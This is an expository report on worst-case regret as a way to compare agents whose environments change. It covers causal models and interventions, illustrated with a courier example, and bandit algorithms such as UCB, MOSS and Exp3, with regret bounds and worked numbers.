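# Worst-case regret as a measure for comparing agents when their environment changes

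## Agents, environments and interventions

Worst-case regret is a measure for comparing decision-makers, such as people, firms or computer programs, whose circumstances may change. Regret is how much less a decision-maker earns than the best available rule of behaviour would have earned in the same circumstances. Worst-case regret is the largest regret over a stated set of circumstances. Researchers have long used the idea to study bandit problems, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Researchers in machine learning and causal inference have since applied it to agents that must act after their surroundings have changed.

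### Agents, policies and returns

An agent is whatever makes the choices, and its environment is everything outside it that responds to them. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a survey of methods by which programs learn to act from rewards, describes their interaction as a loop. The agent keeps an internal state, which summarises what it has observed so far, and chooses an action using its policy, a rule that maps states to actions. The action leads to a new observation, the agent updates its state, and the loop repeats. A policy may be random, for instance by choosing one route with probability two-thirds and another otherwise.

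Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the standard of the task. When such numbers arrive step by step, researchers usually call them rewards. The return of a policy is the total utility or reward it earns in one environment, averaged over chance. Murphy, like many in the field, uses "return" for the total along a single run and "value" for its expectation. Here "return" means the expectation, because that is what matters when comparing agents. If a task has no natural end, the average reward per step replaces the total.

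Suppose a courier can cross a city's river by the Bridge or the Tunnel. The return is the expected number of deliveries per hour, which on a normal day is 10 by the Bridge and 8 by the Tunnel. "Always take the Bridge" is a policy, and so is "take the Bridge unless the radio reports a closure". The return depends on both the courier's policy and conditions in the city, so it can change if either does.

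Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, use a narrower notion of an agent, as something that chooses actions to reach some outcome and would act differently if it knew that the consequences of its actions had changed. A firm, for example, changes its prices when supply or demand changes. A courier that takes the Bridge whatever happens barely meets that description. The looser notion, which counts anything with a policy as an agent, is enough for measuring returns.

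### Causal models

A record of how often things occur together is enough to predict a system that nobody touches. Predicting what follows a change takes a causal model, which consists of variables joined by mechanisms. A variable is any feature that can take different values, and a mechanism is the rule by which a variable gets its value from its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example, with three mechanisms:

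- gas level = gas connected × knob setting
- flame = gas level × igniter
- how well the meat cooks = flame × meat on the grill

If the gas is connected, the knob is at high (3), someone has pressed the igniter and the meat is on, then the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done.

Most environments also involve chance. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, deal with it by giving each variable's function one extra input, a random term that stands for everything the model leaves out. If those random terms are independent of one another, the joint probability of all the variables splits into one factor per mechanism,

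P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ),

where paᵢ stands for the values of the direct causes of variable i. An agent enters such a model as a decision variable that has inputs (what the agent observes) but no mechanism yet. The policy supplies the missing mechanism. With a policy in place, the model yields a probability for every outcome, and from these the policy's return.

The courier's model needs four variables: the number of open lanes on the bridge, the fuel at the depot, the route, and the deliveries per hour. The first three determine the deliveries. The route is the decision, and it does not affect the lanes or the fuel, so the courier's problem is what Richens and Everitt call an unmediated decision task. Predicting a label from data is also an unmediated task, but steering a robot is not, because each movement changes the situation the robot faces next.

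### Interventions, hard and soft

An intervention, written σ, replaces one or more mechanisms and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, so that the flame burns low at any knob setting. The intervention replaces the equation for the flame with flame = 1, and the meat comes out rare. The gas level stays at 3 because the intervention changes the flame and its effects but not its causes.

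Intervening on a variable is different from observing it. Someone who sees a low flame has some reason to think that the knob is at low, but the person who sets the flame with kerosene learns nothing about the knob. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives the example of Cheryl, who is likely to eat a banana and likely to suffer a migraine when she is deficient in potassium, though bananas do her no harm. On days when she eats a banana of her own accord, her chance of a migraine is about 65%. The chance is 26% whether an intervention makes her eat one or keeps her from eating one. An agent that mistook the 65% for the chance under an intervention would avoid bananas without reducing its risk of a migraine.

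All this assumes that the mechanisms an intervention doesn't touch stay the same. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) calls this the principle of independent causal mechanisms and traces early work on it to Haavelmo. The paper also conjectures that small changes in a set of data usually come from changes in a few mechanisms, seldom from changes in all of them at once. Whether the assumption holds depends partly on how good the model is. In a real city, works on the bridge would push traffic into the tunnel, and in a model without a variable for tunnel traffic, that one intervention would seem to alter two mechanisms. In the courier's city, works on the bridge don't divert traffic into the tunnel.

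A hard intervention fixes a variable at some value and cuts it off from its usual causes. A soft intervention changes the variable's distribution but typically leaves its usual causes in place. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) takes its examples from biology, where knocking out a gene is a hard intervention and silencing it is a soft one. The Stanford encyclopedia describes a hypothetical trial that pays regular sums to people on parole to see whether a higher income keeps them from reoffending. This intervention is soft because the payments raise income without fixing it, and savings, job training and help from relatives still affect it.

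Papers differ in how they use "hard" and "soft" for interventions. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) treats the two as opposites and lists other names for them, including "surgical" and "structural" for hard interventions and "parametric" for soft ones. Richens and Everitt count any replacement of a variable's conditional distribution as soft, even one that gives the variable new causes, so a hard intervention is the extreme case of a soft one. The difference matters little for measuring regret, which only requires that σ lead to a definite changed environment. Richens and Everitt write this environment as M(σ), where M is the original model.

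Two further kinds of intervention are useful because they can be defined without knowing the causal graph. A local intervention, written do(V = f(v)), applies a function f to a variable's own value, regardless of the other variables. Examples are shifting an object in a picture by a fixed distance and swapping yes for no. If f is constant, the result is a hard intervention. A mixture carries out intervention σᵢ with probability pᵢ. For example, adding random noise to a sensor reading is a mixture of shifts of different sizes.

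In tasks that unfold over many steps, the mechanisms open to change are fairly standard. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, list five:

- the state in which an episode begins
- the way a state gives rise to an observation
- the way hardware and software carry out the trained policy
- the way one state leads to the next
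- the way rewards arise

An environment changes when its rules change, not merely when things in it move. If obstacles advance one cell at every step under a fixed rule, the environment stays the same even though the scene looks different each moment. It would change if the obstacles switched to moving at random, because that is a new rule. Likewise, a rush hour at five o'clock every day is part of a courier's normal environment.

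Richens and Everitt name two kinds of change that do not fit naturally as interventions in this sense: a change in which variables exist, and selection bias, as when a firm keeps records only of the days on which every parcel arrived. They also hold the agent's utility fixed, so telling a courier to save fuel instead of time changes the task, not the environment. Wibowo and colleagues use a broader definition that includes changes to the reward.

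### The courier's three days

Two interventions can affect the courier. The first is roadworks that close all but one lane of the bridge. The number of open lanes normally follows the city's timetable, but during the roadworks it is fixed at one regardless of the timetable, so this is a hard intervention. The Bridge then brings 2 deliveries an hour and the Tunnel still brings 8. The second is a fuel shortage, in which each tanker reaches the depot with a fraction of its usual load. The depot's fuel still depends on how many tankers come, so this is a soft intervention. The courier can then make few trips by either route, and the Bridge brings 2 deliveries an hour while the Tunnel, in this example, brings 1.

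Three agents do the courier's job, each with its own policy. Their returns, in deliveries per hour, are as follows.

| Agent | Policy | Normal day | Roadworks | Fuel shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always the Bridge | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| B | Always the Tunnel | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| C | Bridge on normal days, Tunnel otherwise | 10 | 8 | 1 |

Agent C can follow its policy only if it can tell a normal day from the others. Richens and Everitt allow the agent more information in their analysis, where the policy may depend on σ itself, as if someone told the agent each morning exactly what had changed. Agent C uses less information than that, since its policy depends only on whether something is wrong.

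### Why a drop in return is ambiguous

Agent A's return falls from 10 to 2 in both the roadworks and the fuel shortage. In the roadworks, A chose badly, because the Tunnel was open and would have brought 8. In the shortage, A took the better of two bad routes, and no other policy would have got more than 2. A drop in return can come from a harder environment, a worse choice or both, and how much each contributed cannot be determined from its size alone.

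Measuring the drop as a percentage does not help. Wibowo and colleagues score robustness this way for several published benchmarks, subtracting the return after the change from the return in training and dividing the result by the return in training. By this formula, Agent A loses 80% in both cases. During the roadworks, Agents B and C both take the Tunnel and each make 8 deliveries an hour, but B's loss is zero and C's is 20% because C made more deliveries on the normal day.

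The same thing happens with real systems. One of the benchmarks tests driving programs in a simulator under weather and lighting that were absent from training. In the hardest weather, a method called SRM earns a return of 45, nearly twice the 23 earned by a method called DrQ. DrQ still looks more robust by percentage, because it loses about 40% of its training return of 38, while SRM loses about 51% of its training return of 92. Wibowo and colleagues print the raw returns beside the percentages for this reason.

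Raw returns do not resolve the difficulty with Agent A. In another of the benchmarks, seven methods learned to control one model of robot arm and then had to work with two others. The controller accepted the same commands as before, but a differently built arm can respond to them with different movements. Returns fell from roughly 405 to 460 in training to between 76 and 103 with the new arms, a loss of about 75% to 84% for every method. The comparison includes no figure for the highest return attainable with the new arms. All seven methods adapted badly if a policy made for those arms could reach 450, but they did nearly as well as possible if no policy could get much beyond 110. Bad adaptation seems more likely because engineers build such arms for much the same jobs, but the percentages do not establish it.

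*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) addresses a related problem for predictive models. Its method divides a model's change in performance into three parts: one due to a larger share of hard but familiar cases, one due to a changed relationship between the inputs and the outcome, and one due to poor performance on cases that were rare or absent in training. This helps in deciding what to repair, but it does not fully separate the difficulty of the task from the quality of the model, because the relationship between inputs and outcome can change by becoming noisier, which makes even the best model do worse.

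All these cases lack a figure for the best that anyone could have done after the change. A causal model can provide it, at least in principle. Everitt and colleagues define the maximum attainable utility of a model as the highest expected utility that any policy reaches in it, and we can calculate the same quantity in the changed model M(σ). We can then compare an agent's return during the roadworks or the shortage with the highest return possible under the same conditions, rather than with the agent's own record on a normal day. Murphy describes regret similarly, as the difference in expected reward between the agent's policy and a reference policy.

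## Regret and worst-case regret in the multi-armed bandit problem

With a causal model of the city, we can calculate the best return that any courier could get. An agent without such a model has to find the best option by trying several, and each trial of a poor one reduces its total return. The multi-armed bandit problem is the simplest version of this difficulty, and researchers developed much of the theory of regret by studying it.

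### The bandit problem

An agent faces K slot machines, called arms, and has n rounds to play. In each round it pulls one arm and receives a random reward. Each arm i has its own reward distribution, with mean μᵢ, that stays the same throughout. Problems where an opponent sets the rewards, or where the distributions drift over time, are different. The agent doesn't know the means and sees only the reward of the arm it pulled. The environment is a list of K distributions, and a policy is a rule that picks the next arm based on earlier pulls and rewards.

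*Bandit Algorithms*, by Lattimore and Szepesvári, traces the bandit problem's name to the 1950s work of Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush, who studied how mice learn which end of a T-shaped maze holds food and then had people play a specially built machine with two levers. The problem goes back to William Thompson in 1933. He had medical trials in mind and thought it cruel to keep assigning patients to treatments blindly while evidence built up about which one worked. Today websites use bandit algorithms to choose advertisements and page layouts.

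Suppose an agent has pulled each of two levers five times. The left lever paid $10 twice and nothing otherwise, an average of $4, and the right lever paid $10 once, an average of $2. Ten pulls remain. The left lever looks better, but five pulls are weak evidence, and an agent that never pulls the right lever again will never find out whether that lever's low average was due to chance. A good policy has to balance exploitation, which is pulling the lever that looks best, with exploration, which is pulling another lever to learn more about it.

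### Realised regret, expected regret and pseudo-regret

Because the distributions don't change, the ideal policy for a given bandit is to pull the arm with the highest mean in every round. This policy is the comparator, even though the agent can't follow it from the start because it doesn't know which arm is best. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, describes regret as a comparison with the best rule in hindsight from a restricted set. In the bandit problem, this set usually contains the K rules "always pull arm i", one for each arm.

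There are several ways to turn this comparison into a number. Let X(i, t) be the reward that arm i would pay in round t, whether or not anyone pulls it, and let Iₜ be the arm that the agent does pull. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, begin with the shortfall in a single run of the game, which is the realised regret:

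realised regret = maxᵢ Σₜ X(i, t) − Σₜ X(Iₜ, t).

The expected regret is the average of this quantity over all the randomness in the rewards and in the policy:

expected regret = E[ maxᵢ Σₜ X(i, t) − Σₜ X(Iₜ, t) ].

The pseudo-regret has the same ingredients, but the maximum comes outside the expectation. With μ* for the highest of the means, it simplifies:

pseudo-regret = maxᵢ E[ Σₜ X(i, t) − Σₜ X(Iₜ, t) ] = nμ* − E[ Σₜ μ(Iₜ) ].

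Expected regret takes the maximum over the arms' actual totals, so it compares the agent with whichever arm paid most in that run, while pseudo-regret takes the maximum over their expected totals and compares the agent with the arm that is best on average. For example, if two arms both pay 1 with probability one-half and 0 otherwise, every policy earns 500 on average over 1,000 rounds, so the pseudo-regret is zero. But one arm will usually pay more than the other by luck. The luckier arm pays about 509 on average, so the expected regret is about 9 for every policy, and it grows to about 89 after 100,000 rounds.

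Expected regret thus penalizes the agent for failing to foresee chance events. Those chance differences grow like √n, so, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out, one cannot in general hope to prove an upper bound on expected regret that grows more slowly than √n. Pseudo-regret never exceeds expected regret and can grow as slowly as the logarithm of n. Most work on bandits with fixed distributions reports it. Pseudo-regret also fits the general definition of regret as a difference between two returns, because nμ* is the ideal policy's return and the subtracted term is the return of the agent's policy.

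Authors don't agree on the names. Lattimore and Szepesvári call this last quantity "the regret" and reserve "pseudo-regret" for the version before averaging, nμ* − Σₜ μ(Iₜ), which varies from run to run. Below, the regret of a bandit policy means the pseudo-regret as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi define it, which is cumulative over all n rounds.

### Regret as gaps times pulls

Let Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ be the gap of arm i, the amount by which its mean falls short of the best, and let Tᵢ(n) be the number of times the agent pulls arm i in n rounds. The pulls of all the arms add up to n, so the ideal policy's return can be written as

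nμ* = Σᵢ E[Tᵢ(n)] μ*.

Each pull of arm i brings μᵢ on average, so the agent's return is Σᵢ E[Tᵢ(n)] μᵢ. Subtracting one from the other gives

pseudo-regret = Σᵢ Δᵢ E[Tᵢ(n)].

Suppose that two arms pay 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and that an agent pulls the worse arm 150 times on average in 1,000 rounds. The gap between the arms is 0.1, so the regret is 0.1 × 150 = 15. This is the difference between the ideal policy's expected earnings of 600 and the agent's expected earnings of 850 × 0.6 + 150 × 0.5 = 585.

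The formula lets us study regret by counting how often a policy pulls each inferior arm. Pulls of the best arm add no regret. If the agent pulls inferior arms in a fixed share of rounds, however small, its regret grows in proportion to n, which researchers call linear regret. An agent that chose between these two arms by tossing a coin would have a regret of 50 after 1,000 rounds and 50,000 after a million. If regret grows more slowly than n, the share of rounds in which the agent pulls an inferior arm shrinks towards zero.

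Learning from rewards doesn't by itself prevent linear regret. Lattimore and Szepesvári set an exercise on follow-the-leader, a policy that tries each arm once and then always pulls the one with the higher average reward so far. The exercise uses two arms with the same means, 0.5 and 0.6. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better arm gives a reward of 0 on its first trial and the worse arm gives 1. The agent then pulls the worse arm in every remaining round, because that arm's average always stays above 0. This outcome alone adds 0.2 × 0.1 × 999, or about 20, to the expected regret over 1,000 rounds, and about 20,000 over a million.

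### Simple regret

Sometimes only the agent's final choice matters, not the rewards it collects along the way. For example, a company may test two designs of a web page for a month and then keep one of them for years. The natural measure is then simple regret, μ* − E[μ(J)], which is the expected gap between the mean reward of the best arm and that of the arm J that the agent settles on at the end.

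Earning rewards and identifying the best arm can conflict, as Jamieson observes in *Some Notes on Multi-armed Bandits*. In the earlier example, the arms have means 0.6 and 0.5. An agent that pulls each arm 500 times and then picks the one with the higher average has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the wrong arm, so its simple regret is less than 0.0001. Its cumulative regret over those 1,000 rounds is 50, compared with 15 for the agent that pulled the worse arm only 150 times. The second agent earned more but has less evidence about the worse arm.

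### From one bandit to a class of bandits

So far the regret belongs to one policy on one bandit. An agent that doesn't know which bandit it faces needs a policy that does reasonably well on all the candidates. Let C be the class of bandits that the agent might face, and Rₙ(π, ν) the regret of policy π on bandit ν after n rounds. The worst-case regret of the policy over the class is

Rₙ(π, C) = sup { Rₙ(π, ν) : ν in C }.

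The supremum, "sup", is the largest regret in the class or, if there is no largest, the smallest number that none of the regrets exceeds. Each policy has its own worst case. The minimax regret is the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can reach:

R*ₙ(C) = inf over π of Rₙ(π, C).

The infimum, "inf", is the counterpart of the supremum for smallest values. Lattimore and Szepesvári describe the definition as a two-move game in which the agent announces a policy, and then an opponent who has read it picks the bandit in C on which the policy has the most regret. The opponent picks before play starts and can't change the machines afterwards.

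Among two-armed bandits whose mean rewards differ by at most 1, the policy "always pull the left arm" has zero regret whenever the left arm is better. Its worst-case regret over n rounds is n, which occurs when the right arm is better by 1. Choosing an arm by coin toss in every round lowers the worst-case regret to n/2, and policies that learn from the rewards lower it much further.

The class needs a limit like this on the gaps. Without it, a policy that tries each arm even once could lose an arbitrarily large amount on a single pull, so every sensible policy would have infinite worst-case regret. A larger class represents an agent that knows less, and enlarging the class can raise the worst-case regret but never lower it. A worst-case regret therefore means little without the class of bandits and the number of rounds.

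Herbert Robbins introduced both regret and minimax regret to the study of bandits in 1952, shortly after the statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimising the largest regret as a general rule for decisions. In 1960, Walter Vogel published a precise minimax analysis of two-armed bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, the earliest work on lower bounds on bandit regret that Lattimore and Szepesvári know of. In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Robbins studied how regret grows with the number of rounds on one fixed bandit. Their paper already contains the formula that multiplies each arm's gap by its number of pulls and adds up the results.

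### The hardest gap is intermediate

The worst bandit the opponent can choose has an intermediate gap. A larger gap makes each mistake add more regret, but it also makes the arms easier to tell apart. A simple policy called explore-then-commit illustrates this tradeoff. It pulls each of two arms τ times, then pulls the one with the higher average for the rest of the game.

Jamieson works out its regret for rewards that have a variance of 1 and roughly follow a bell curve. The agent commits to the right arm as long as neither average strays from its true mean by more than half the gap. The chance of such an error falls exponentially with τΔ², and τ = 8 log(4n)/Δ² pulls of each arm are enough to push it below 1/n. (All logarithms here are natural.) Ignoring rounding, the regret then has two parts:

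- During exploration the agent pulls the worse arm τ times, at a cost of τΔ = 8 log(4n)/Δ.
- After a wrong commitment it loses at most nΔ, and since this happens with probability at most 1/n, the expected cost is at most Δ.

No policy can lose more than nΔ in total, even by pulling the worse arm every time. Together these facts give

regret ≤ min { nΔ, Δ + 8 log(4n)/Δ }.

For 10,000 rounds, the two limits come out as follows.

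| Gap Δ | nΔ | Δ + 8 log(4n)/Δ | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 86 | 86 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 170 | 170 |
| 0.0921 | 921 | 921 | 921 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 8,477 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 84,773 | 10 |

In a game of 10,000 rounds with a gap of 0.5, the agent can identify the better arm after about 340 pulls of each and play it for the rest of the game. If the gap is 0.001, the agent can't tell the arms apart in 10,000 rounds, but even the worst possible play gives a regret of only 10. The worst gap is near 0.09, which is large enough for mistakes to add up but too small for the agent to detect quickly. This gap is √(8 log(4n)/n), so it shrinks as the game gets longer. With a million rounds it is about 0.011, and the limit on regret there is about 11,000, which is about twelve times the limit for a game one hundredth as long.

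The figure of 921 is a loose upper bound. At that gap, an agent that ignored its rewards and alternated between the arms would have a regret of only 460. A tighter bound in Lattimore and Szepesvári peaks at about 243 for 10,000 rounds, at a gap near 0.033. The hump remains, but it is lower and occurs at a smaller gap. They also simulated the policy over 1,000 rounds for gaps between 0 and 1, with 100,000 runs for each gap, and the measured regret stayed quite close to the tighter bound.

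A more serious problem is that the right length of exploration depends on Δ, which the agent doesn't know. If the agent has to fix τ in advance from n alone, it will do badly on some bandits, because a short exploration can misidentify the better arm when the gap is small, and a long one wastes pulls when the gap is large. With a fixed length, worst-case regret grows at best like n^(2/3), which is faster than √n. One remedy is to let the agent keep exploring until the averages are clearly apart.

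Another is the upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB. For each arm it adds to the average reward so far a bonus that shrinks as the pulls of that arm accumulate, and it pulls the arm with the highest total. An arm gets a pull either because it has paid well or because the agent has seen little of it. For the same kind of rewards, Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that a version of UCB has regret of at most

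3 Σᵢ Δᵢ + Σᵢ 16 log(n)/Δᵢ,

where the second sum leaves out the best arm. With two arms, a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, this comes to about 296. Explore-then-commit has a guarantee of 170 in the same situation, but only if someone tells the agent the gap.

### Logarithmic growth and square-root growth

On any fixed bandit, then, UCB's regret grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Lai and Robbins showed that no policy can do fundamentally better, provided that it is not tailored to a few bandits at the expense of the others. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove this for arms that pay 0 or 1. They consider policies that, on every such bandit, pull each inferior arm less often than any positive power of n in the long run. For these policies,

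lim inf Rₙ / log n ≥ Σᵢ Δᵢ / kl(μᵢ, μ*),

where the sum runs over the inferior arms and

kl(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The left side is the lowest level to which the ratio of regret to log n keeps returning as n grows. The Kullback–Leibler divergence kl(p, q) measures how much evidence an average pull of an arm with mean p provides against its mean being q. When the divergence is small, the agent needs many pulls before it can safely dismiss an inferior arm. It can't skip them, because the class contains a bandit that differs only in that this arm is the best.

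For arms with means 0.6 and 0.5, the divergence is about 0.0204, and the regret must eventually grow at least as fast as 4.9 log n. Over a million rounds, 4.9 log n is about 68, while the ideal policy would earn 600,000. The result applies to the long run and sets no minimum for a short game, so an agent could have a regret of 15 after 1,000 rounds even though the formula gives 34.

For the class of bandit problems with K arms and gaps of at most 1, the minimax regret over n rounds grows like √(Kn). Quadrupling either the number of rounds or the number of arms therefore doubles the worst-case regret.

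Both results hold because they take limits in a different order. For the logarithmic result, we fix the bandit first and then let n grow. The gap stays the same, so n eventually becomes large enough for the agent to tell the arms apart. For the worst case, we fix n first and then choose the bandit that causes the most regret, whose gap is of the order of √(K/n). In a longer game, that bandit becomes easy and one with a smaller gap becomes the worst case, so no single bandit produces √n regret at every horizon. This is consistent with the factor 1/Δ in the logarithmic guarantee, which grows without bound as the gap Δ goes to zero.

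### Why no policy can beat √(Kn)

Explore-then-commit and UCB do badly at intermediate gaps, and no cleverer policy can avoid this. The proof takes any policy and constructs two bandits that the policy cannot tell apart but that require opposite behaviour. Lattimore and Szepesvári give the full proof for normally distributed rewards with variance 1.

In the first bandit, arm 1 has mean Δ and the other K − 1 arms have mean 0. Because the policy has only n pulls, it must pull at least one of these other arms, arm i, no more than n/(K − 1) times on average. The second bandit is the same, except that arm i has mean 2Δ and is therefore the best arm.

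On the first bandit, an agent that pulls arm 1 in at most half of the rounds loses at least nΔ/2. On the second, it loses at least nΔ/2 if it pulls arm 1 in more than half. To do well on both, the agent would have to behave differently on each, but the only evidence about which one it faces comes from arm i, which it hardly ever pulls. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between everything the agent might observe on the first bandit and everything it might observe on the second is the expected number of pulls of arm i times (2Δ)²/2, so it is at most 2nΔ²/(K − 1). A general inequality of Bretagnolle and Huber turns a small divergence into a high chance of error, and with it the two regrets satisfy

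Rₙ(first) + Rₙ(second) ≥ (nΔ/4) exp(−2nΔ²/(K − 1)).

The opponent still has to choose Δ. A large value makes mistakes costly but the bandits easy to distinguish, and the exponential term collapses. A small value has the opposite effect. With Δ = √((K − 1)/(4n)) the exponent is −1/2, and the larger of the two regrets must be at least half of the total. This gives the theorem: if n is at least K − 1, every policy has some bandit with means between 0 and 1 on which

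Rₙ ≥ √((K − 1)n) / 27.

With two arms and 10,000 rounds, Δ is 0.005. The first arm has mean 0.005, and the second has mean either 0 or 0.01. Even if the agent pulled the second arm in every round, its average reward would have a standard error of 0.01, as large as the difference the agent needs to detect.

An algorithm called MOSS, short for "minimax optimal strategy in the stochastic case", matches this growth. It resembles UCB, but its bonus for an arm vanishes once the arm has been pulled n/K times, its equal share of the rounds. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that its regret is at most 39√(Kn) plus the sum of the gaps. Together the two theorems establish how fast the minimax regret grows, but they leave a wide range for its size. In the example with two arms and 10,000 rounds, the lower limit is 3.7 and the upper one is above 5,500. Choosing an arm by coin toss in every round would give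 a regret of at most 5,000 when gaps are at most 1. The constants come from proofs designed to be simple and are not forecasts of the regret.

### How the ranking of two algorithms can flip

An algorithm with lower worst-case regret can still have higher regret on a particular bandit. For example, if the left arm has mean reward 0.6 and the right arm 0.5, a policy that always pulls the left arm has no regret, while UCB has some because it has to try the right arm. Comparing the two on this bandit alone would favor the fixed policy, which few people would choose. Over the whole class of bandits, UCB does better, because the fixed policy's worst-case regret is linear in the number of pulls.

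The same can happen between two serious algorithms. UCB's worst-case guarantee grows like √(Kn log n), slightly faster than the √(Kn) of MOSS, so MOSS has the better guarantee for long enough games. But Lattimore and Szepesvári construct a bandit with K arms and n = K³ rounds on which MOSS does much worse. The best arm has mean 0, the second has mean −1/K, and all the rest have mean −1. UCB's regret is of the order of K log K, and that of MOSS is of the order of K². With 100 arms and a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, UCB's regret is about 460 and that of MOSS is about 10,000.

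The shrinking bonus seems to be the cause. An agent needs around K² pulls of each of the top two arms to tell them apart, and MOSS stops adding a bonus to an arm after K² pulls. MOSS therefore has a fair chance of settling on the second-best arm, which adds 1/K to its regret in each of K³ rounds. UCB keeps a bonus for longer and settles on the best arm. The worst-case criterion doesn't reflect this difference, because a regret of K² is still within a constant factor of √(Kn), which equals K² for this bandit.

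This weakness concerns more than one algorithm. An exactly minimax policy is usually too hard to compute, and Lattimore and Szepesvári question whether it would be desirable anyway. In classical statistics, minimising the worst case often produces a rule that performs equally well everywhere, and a bandit policy like that would miss the chance to do better on easy bandits. They prefer a policy with slightly higher worst-case regret but much lower regret when the gaps are large.

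Such a compromise is possible, at least up to constant factors. In 2012 Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi listed as an open problem how to combine the guarantee of MOSS with better regret on individual bandits. Lattimore later published AdaUCB, which adjusts each arm's bonus according to how often the agent has pulled the other arms. Its worst-case regret grows like √(Kn), its regret is never more than a constant factor worse than UCB's, and in the long run it matches the lower bound of Lai and Robbins. A policy that always pulls the left arm still has lower regret on the half of two-armed bandits where that arm is better, but no algorithm can match it there without linear regret on others.

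Pseudo-regret is also an average over runs, so two policies with similar pseudo-regret can carry very different risks. For two arms with normally distributed rewards, Lattimore and Szepesvári describe two kinds of outcome for a finely tuned algorithm. With a small probability p, the agent misidentifies the better arm and its regret is about nΔ. Otherwise, its regret is about log(1/p)/Δ. The designer can lower p by making the agent explore more. With 10,000 rounds and a gap of 0.5, and again leaving out constants, average regret is lowest, at about 18, when p is 1 in 2,500. A far more cautious setting, with p at 1 in 25 million, averages about 34. The first setting has lower pseudo-regret, but in one run in 2,500 its regret is about 5,000.

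## Regret when payoffs change during play

The guarantees for UCB and MOSS assume that each arm's reward distribution stays the same throughout. Someone who repeatedly chooses a route for sending data across a network can't rely on this, because the delay on each route depends on other traffic. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) uses this example to introduce the adversarial bandit problem, which makes no statistical assumptions about the rewards and requires only that they lie in a known range, here from 0 to 1.

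Before play starts, an opponent sets the reward of every arm in every round. The agent sees only the reward of the arm it pulls. Auer and colleagues define "worst-case regret" as how much less the agent earns in total than another sequence of pulls would have earned, and they seek bounds on it that hold for any rewards the opponent sets. They call it "weak regret" when the other sequence pulls the single best arm in every round. Below, "worst-case regret" has the meaning given earlier in this report, not theirs.

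The agent has to randomise. If it doesn't, the opponent can predict which of two arms it will pull in each round, and make that arm pay 0 and the other pay 1. The agent then earns nothing, while one of the arms pays at least n/2 over n rounds.

### How Exp3 works

Auer and colleagues propose an algorithm called Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". It keeps a weight wᵢ for each arm, starting at 1, and repeats four steps:

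1. Give each arm the probability pᵢ = (1 − γ) wᵢ / (w₁ + … + w_K) + γ/K, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent explores at random.
2. Pull an arm at random according to these probabilities and receive its reward x.
3. Estimate the reward of the pulled arm as x/pᵢ and that of every other arm as 0.
4. Multiply the weight of the pulled arm by exp(γ × estimate / K), and leave the other weights alone.

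Dividing by the probability in step 3 makes up for the rounds in which the agent doesn't see an arm's payoff. If an arm would pay 0.8 and the agent pulls it with probability 0.25, the estimate is 3.2 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.8. With two arms and γ = 0.1, the agent starts by pulling each arm with probability 0.5. If it pulls the left arm and gets 0.8, the estimate is 1.6, the left arm's weight rises to about 1.083, and the probability of pulling it again rises to about 0.518.

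If γ is tuned to the number of rounds, the expected regret of Exp3 against the best fixed arm is at most

2.63 √(nK ln K)

for any rewards the opponent can choose. The expectation is over the agent's own random choices. For two arms and 10,000 rounds the limit is about 310. The lower limit of order √(Kn) for arms with fixed distributions applies here too, so Exp3 comes within a factor of √(ln K) of the best possible growth.

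The regret of a single run can be much higher than the average because the estimates vary so much. It might be of the order of n^(3/4), or 1,000 when n is 10,000. A variant called Exp3.P adds a bonus for uncertainty, much as UCB does, and keeps the regret near √(Kn) with high probability.

### Fixed and moving comparators

The guarantee for Exp3 compares the agent with one arm pulled in every round. When payoffs change, that arm may do badly. Suppose two arms have payoffs of exactly 0.8 and 0.2, which swap after 500 of 1,000 rounds. Pulling either arm throughout earns 500, while always pulling whichever arm is currently better earns 800.

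Dynamic regret uses the moving comparator. With μᵢ(t) for the mean reward of arm i in round t, it is

dynamic regret = Σₜ maxᵢ μᵢ(t) − E[ Σₜ μ(Iₜ, t) ],

where Iₜ is again the arm that the agent pulls. Three agents that all start on the 0.8 arm compare as follows.

| Agent | Total reward | Regret against the best fixed arm | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 500 | 0 | 300 |
| Switches 50 rounds late | 770 | −270 | 30 |
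| Switches at once | 800 | −300 | 0 |

The agent that never switches seems to perform perfectly when compared with a fixed arm, even though it plays the wrong arm for half the game. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) point out in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* that the gap between the two comparators can grow in proportion to n, so low regret against a fixed arm does not guarantee low dynamic regret.

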